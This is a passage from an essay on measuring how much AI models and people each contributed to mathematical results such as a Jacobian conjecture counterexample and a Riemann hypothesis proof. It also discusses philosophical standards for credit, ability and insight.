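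| Vary $n$ | Generator and selector | How much the extra candidates contributed |
| Repeat the run | Everything | Whether the success was a fluke |

If an older model finds the same proof with ten times as many attempts, the newer model has saved about 3 bits of search. That may matter a lot for the budget, but it doesn't mean the discovery depended on the newer model. GPT-6 Astra clearly showed ability by solving one Erdős problem in all six attempts, but its one success in three attempts at another could much more easily have been luck.

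The same approach works for people. For example, the researchers who changed the polynomials get most of the credit for the better bound on the uncertainty inequality, because the choice of search method made no difference. An experimenter can also remove a person's hints and see whether the hit rate falls.

Repeating a run has limits. If ten repeats all fail, the hit rate could still be as high as 26%. Once someone has published the answer, a new model may have seen it in training, so the repeat should use the original model without internet access.

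### The Jacobian counterexample

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a good test of the formula because it is short and easy to check. It maps three numbers to three others using polynomials of degree at most seven. By Tao's count, the 360 coefficients must satisfy about 1,300 equations for the Jacobian determinant to be constant, so a solution looks very unlikely.

The map's 360 coefficients are all whole numbers between −12 and 12. A blind searcher who picks each one from those 25 values would have to supply about 1,670 bits to hit this exact map. Other maps also refute the conjecture, so finding a counterexample would take fewer bits, though nobody knows how many fewer.

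The figure falls sharply for a searcher who assumes some structure. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen start from a symmetry of the map. If we multiply the first input by some number, divide the second by it and divide the third by its square, the outputs change in the same way. A map of degree seven with this symmetry has at most 26 coefficients instead of 360, and the condition on the determinant becomes at most 36 equations. The same blind draw is then worth about 121 bits. They add two conditions, one of which is that the third variable never appears squared, and prove that only the map's own 16 terms remain, which reduces the figure to about 74 bits. However, they chose those conditions knowing the answer, and they don't explain the values of the coefficients.

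Tao does explain the coefficients, by deriving the map from the multiplication of polynomials. The cubic polynomial

$$(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, because any of the three factors can serve as the linear one. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, and nobody who sees only the cubic can tell which pair it came from. Multiplication is not reversible as a whole.

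Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic is reversible near any particular pair, provided the two polynomials share no root. Suppose the linear polynomial has the root 1 and the quadratic has the roots 2 and 3. If someone changes both slightly, the cubic's roots might move to 1.01, 2.02 and 2.99. The root near 1 must still belong to the linear polynomial, and the other two to the quadratic. With one further condition to fix the scale, the cubic then determines both polynomials.

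This is almost the required counterexample, but the pairs have five coefficients and the cubics have four. Tao uses the scale condition to remove one dimension from the pairs, then restricts the cubics by a linear equation, which leaves three dimensions on each side. The remaining pairs must also be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, meaning that three free coordinates describe all of them through polynomials. There are essentially three kinds of linear equation, and only one works. Tao calls this a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine* (2026) later gave an explanation that doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates.

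For someone who already has the idea of multiplying polynomials, selecting the right one of three equations takes only 1.6 bits. The same map therefore takes about 1,670, 121 or 1.6 bits to select, depending on what we assume the searcher knows. Tao's judgement about brute force still stands, because even 121 bits would require far more blind draws than is practical. But most of the difficulty was in finding the right kind of structure, and the formula does not measure how hard that was. It was probably not easy, because mathematicians had been working on the conjecture since 1939.

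It is also unclear whether Claude Fable used this structure. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit notes that nobody published the model's reasoning and describes an attempt to reconstruct it. One copy of Fable saw the answer and wrote a guide to finding it without giving it away. A second copy followed the guide, and SonOfLilit added hints when the task was too hard and removed details when it was too easy. The length of the shortest guide that works roughly indicates how much information the model lacks. But a guide written by a model that has seen the answer may reveal more than it seems to, and the second copy may have taken a different route from the original run.

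### The Riemann hypothesis and human guidance

A person contributed much more visibly to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a related problem about functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times a function equals zero at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers.

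Alpöge writes that he set out to combine two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right full-scale version of that setting. Claude then went well beyond him by proposing a chain of theta lifts to imitate multiplicity. Theta lifts are constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length grows with the square root of the range of numbers under study, and Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

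Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account shows that he helped, but not that his help was necessary. If his choice of setting raised Claude's chance of success from one in a million to one in ten, it contributed about 17 bits, but it contributed almost nothing if Claude would have found the setting anyway.

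The closest thing to a test is an earlier run on the same problem. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude worked on the hypothesis with little human input beyond encouragement such as "keep going". According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of Claude to check its work. It found a new result related to the hypothesis, but the mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from these approaches to a full proof.

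The contrast fits Marcus's view, but the two efforts differed in more than a mathematician's guidance. The second came months later, and Alpöge's timeline of it begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. A proper test would give the same version of Claude the same published results and budget, with and without a mathematician's guidance.

Several other people can claim some of the credit, including whoever chose the question. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the conjecture was on a list of 18 important problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale published in 1998. If Alpöge would otherwise have picked from that list at random, Mathew's suggestion supplied about 4 bits of information.

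Suggesting the Riemann hypothesis would have been worth very little because every mathematician already knew of it, but thinking of it first was worth much more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that the questions machines generate are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He also noted that both problems are named after the people who posed them.

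Credit also belongs to the people who built what the search relied on. Marcus stresses the role of Lean and its library Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics written by at least hundreds of people over several years. Without a proof checker, nobody could have confirmed a 17-million-line proof within a day.

These contributions were essential, but the same tools were available to many attempts that failed. Mathlib helps explain why anyone could produce and check such a proof in 2026, but a guiding idea that other attempts lacked better explains why Alpöge and Claude were the ones who did. How we divide the credit depends on which of these we are trying to explain.

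People assign credit in different ways. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude. Ramos and colleagues note in their check of the Jacobian counterexample that the announcement credits Mathew with the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

### Results that are new, useful and surprising

A system can deserve credit for a result that is not an insight. Whether it is one depends on the standard we use.

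Under the simplest standard, only the result matters. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, adopts Margaret Boden's definition of a creative product as novel, surprising and valuable. Halina applies it to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo often played moves that contradicted expert advice. For instance, according to a Go proverb, the second line from the edge is the route to defeat, but AlphaGo introduced a successful sequence of repeated moves along it.

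The Jacobian counterexample was new and surprising, but mathematicians disagree about its value. In Smithsonian Magazine, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg compares it to a stone tablet that says cancer can be cured. People want to learn something from an answer, and the bare statement teaches them very little. By contrast, mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so only the proof and its timing could surprise them (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

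A standard based only on results also doesn't depend on how they came about. Someone who produced the counterexample by typing at random would meet it as fully as Claude Fable did. Simonton's formula for creativity would even give the typist a higher score than it would give a mathematician who had good reason to expect the map to work.

### Success through ability

Philosophers who study knowledge have a way to exclude the typist. Ernest Sosa compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow. A gust of wind may blow a skilled archer's arrow off course before another blows it back to the target. The shot was skilful and accurate, but the archer's skill doesn't explain why it hit. Sosa holds that a belief is knowledge only if it is true because of the believer's ability, and John Greco similarly treats knowledge as a success that earns the knower credit.

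Having an ability doesn't require succeeding most of the time. A baseball player who gets a hit in three out of ten attempts is very good. Similarly, a generator with a hit rate of $2^{-10}$ shows great ability if a blind draw succeeds only once in $2^{100}$ attempts, even though nearly all the generator's candidates fail. With 3,000 candidates and an error-free judge, the whole system succeeds about 95% of the time, so its success isn't luck either.

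By this standard, the typist is easy to rule out. Blind guessing had practically no chance of finding the Jacobian counterexample, even for a searcher who knew about its symmetry, and this is even more obvious for a proof with 17 million lines. Something in the process that produced them, whether a model, a person or a program that the model ran, must have supplied most of the bits. Less extreme luck is still possible. If Claude Fable's chance of finding the map was one in 1,000, its success took both considerable ability and luck, and only repeated runs could show how much of each.

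Luck can also come from the judge. In an example Alvin Goldman made famous, a driver looks at a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. The driver correctly believes that it is a barn but would have believed the same of the fakes, so many philosophers deny that this is knowledge. Likewise, if half of the programs that pass a weak test suite are wrong, a developer who trusts the suite and installs a correct program has been lucky, even if the model wrote it with great skill.

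Jennifer Lackey objects to tying knowledge to credit. In her example, a visitor to Chicago asks a stranger for directions to a famous tower. The visitor then knows where the tower is, but the stranger deserves most of the credit. Greco replies that credit can be shared, as when a footballer scores an easy goal from a brilliant pass. Similarly, someone who asks an AI system a question and publishes the answer may well know that the answer is correct, especially after a proof checker has accepted it, and still deserve little of the credit for finding it. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof was much larger than the visitor's part in finding the tower, since he chose the setting in which Claude worked.

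But the ability standard leaves out understanding. A system might reliably find correct proofs without anyone, including the system, understanding why the theorems are true.

### Understanding that transfers

Halina takes a stricter standard from research on animals. Psychologists have defined insight as when a complete solution emerges suddenly, without trial and error. A raven that has never seen food hanging on a long string may peck at the string a few times, then pull up a length, hold it down with its foot and repeat this until it reaches the food. Researchers who credit the raven with insight think it first tried out the actions in its mind.

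On this view, insight can involve trial and error as long as the trials take place in the mind, which makes it very similar to Campbell's "thought trials". The distinction between trials in the mind and trials in the world is useful for a raven, which risks injury or wasted effort when it experiments in the world, but less useful in mathematics, where nearly every trial is a piece of reasoning. It is hard to say whether the 650 failed ideas in Claude's August run count as trials in the world or as planning.

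Halina's second requirement is an understanding of general properties, such as rigidity or weight, that an animal can apply to unfamiliar problems. One impressive performance is not enough to show this understanding. A crow named Betty became famous for bending a wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. But she sometimes then used the wrong end of a tool she had modified, and researchers later learned that wild crows of her species make hooked tools naturally. A language model that produces a good proof may likewise be drawing on a similar one in its training data, so researchers have to test it on variations of the problem.

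AlphaGo meets the first requirement but not the second. One of its neural networks, trained on 28.4 million positions from human games and then on games against itself, proposes promising moves. Another estimates who is likely to win from a given position. The program uses both to simulate many continuations before it chooses a move, and by design it explores some moves that the first network rates as unlikely. Halina regards this as a form of planning.

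Halina reports that the first network, which is the generator, played without the search and won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur program. Much of AlphaGo's skill was therefore already in its proposals. But AlphaGo can't play even slight variations of Go. Human players adapt easily to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, while AlphaGo would need new training to play it.

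Insight doesn't seem to require fully general understanding, since a Go master may have a real insight into a position that is no use outside Go. But AlphaGo fails on Tibetan Go, which is a much easier test because it is nearly the same game. Halina doesn't deny that AlphaGo is creative. It lacked the proverbs that made human players overlook good moves, and its play changed how people think about the game.

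Halina's conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to language models, which work across many subjects and can follow a rule change stated in a sentence. But they may still fail to transfer a particular idea. Researchers could test this directly by showing a model the Jacobian counterexample in three dimensions, asking it for a different kind of counterexample in four, and comparing its success with that of a model that hadn't seen the first one.

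### Verified first, understood later

Several people checked the Jacobian counterexample before anyone had explained it in public. Mathew told Roytburg that one could confirm the map was correct, but it would be nice to have a story about it. Buzzard thinks understanding something means making it fit in your brain well enough to reproduce the result from the idea. For example, he knows without a calculator that 131 times 137 is not four million, because the product of two odd numbers is odd.

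Alpöge posted the map on 19 July, and a geometric explanation appeared the next day. *Divisors in projective bundles* credits this explanation to a comment by Andy Jiang, who also used AI to find it. Tao published his version on 21 July and disclosed that he had discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to check some calculations. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gives another route to such a map.

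These explanations pass Buzzard's test, since a reader who starts from the multiplication of polynomials can work out the map. They also apply beyond the original map. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) uses David Speyer's geometric explanation, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, to construct counterexamples in every dimension above two. In these counterexamples, a typical point can have as many starting points as one likes.

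The large number of starting points is better evidence of understanding than the extra dimensions, because controlling how many points share a destination requires knowing why three points shared one in the original counterexample. Anyone can turn a three-dimensional counterexample into a four-dimensional one by adding a fourth number that the map leaves unchanged, and Ramos and colleagues formally verified this.

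The structure these explanations describe was in the map from the start, since the map would be related to polynomial multiplication in the same way even if nobody had noticed. In that sense, Tao and the others uncovered something. But insight also requires understanding the structure, so whether theirs was new depends on how Claude Fable found the map. If the model used that structure, the people who explained the map were rediscovering an insight the model already had. If it used a large computation guided by symmetry, the insight was new when Jiang and the AI system he used found it. Without a record of the model's reasoning, both remain possible. A model's later ability to explain the map wouldn't settle the matter, because it could have worked out the explanation afterwards, as people did.

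The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still at an earlier stage. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge first described the argument as more than 250,000 pages long in ordinary mathematical writing. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and put the length at 60,000 pages, most of which he thinks will turn out to be unnecessary.

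Alpöge can describe the strategy and say which earlier argument it extends, so there is already some understanding of the proof. Whether it contains a deep new idea is harder to tell. Tao said in March that a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to the deep searches of the chess computer Deep Blue. But Alpöge describes simple new ideas from the toy setting and a surprising use of theta lifts. Williams reasonably concludes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to judge.

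De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight. By that definition the Lean file is not yet a proof. They are right that mathematicians want more than to know whether a result is true, but their definition obscures the difference between having good reason to believe a result and understanding it. The file gives excellent grounds for believing the hypothesis, and mathematicians can rely on it in other work before they understand it. De Toffoli and Duede also note that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, so a proof that people find intelligible may be less certain than one that only a machine has checked.

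McBurnett quotes Tao's proposal that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on digesting proofs, so that a theorem gets its "right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians have begun digesting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne's talk nearly overfilled a lecture theatre in Cambridge. If mathematicians can reduce the proof's 60,000 pages to a few ideas that also solve other problems, the proof will have contained those ideas before any reader could find them. If they can't, they will have a correct theorem but will still have to look for the reason it is true.
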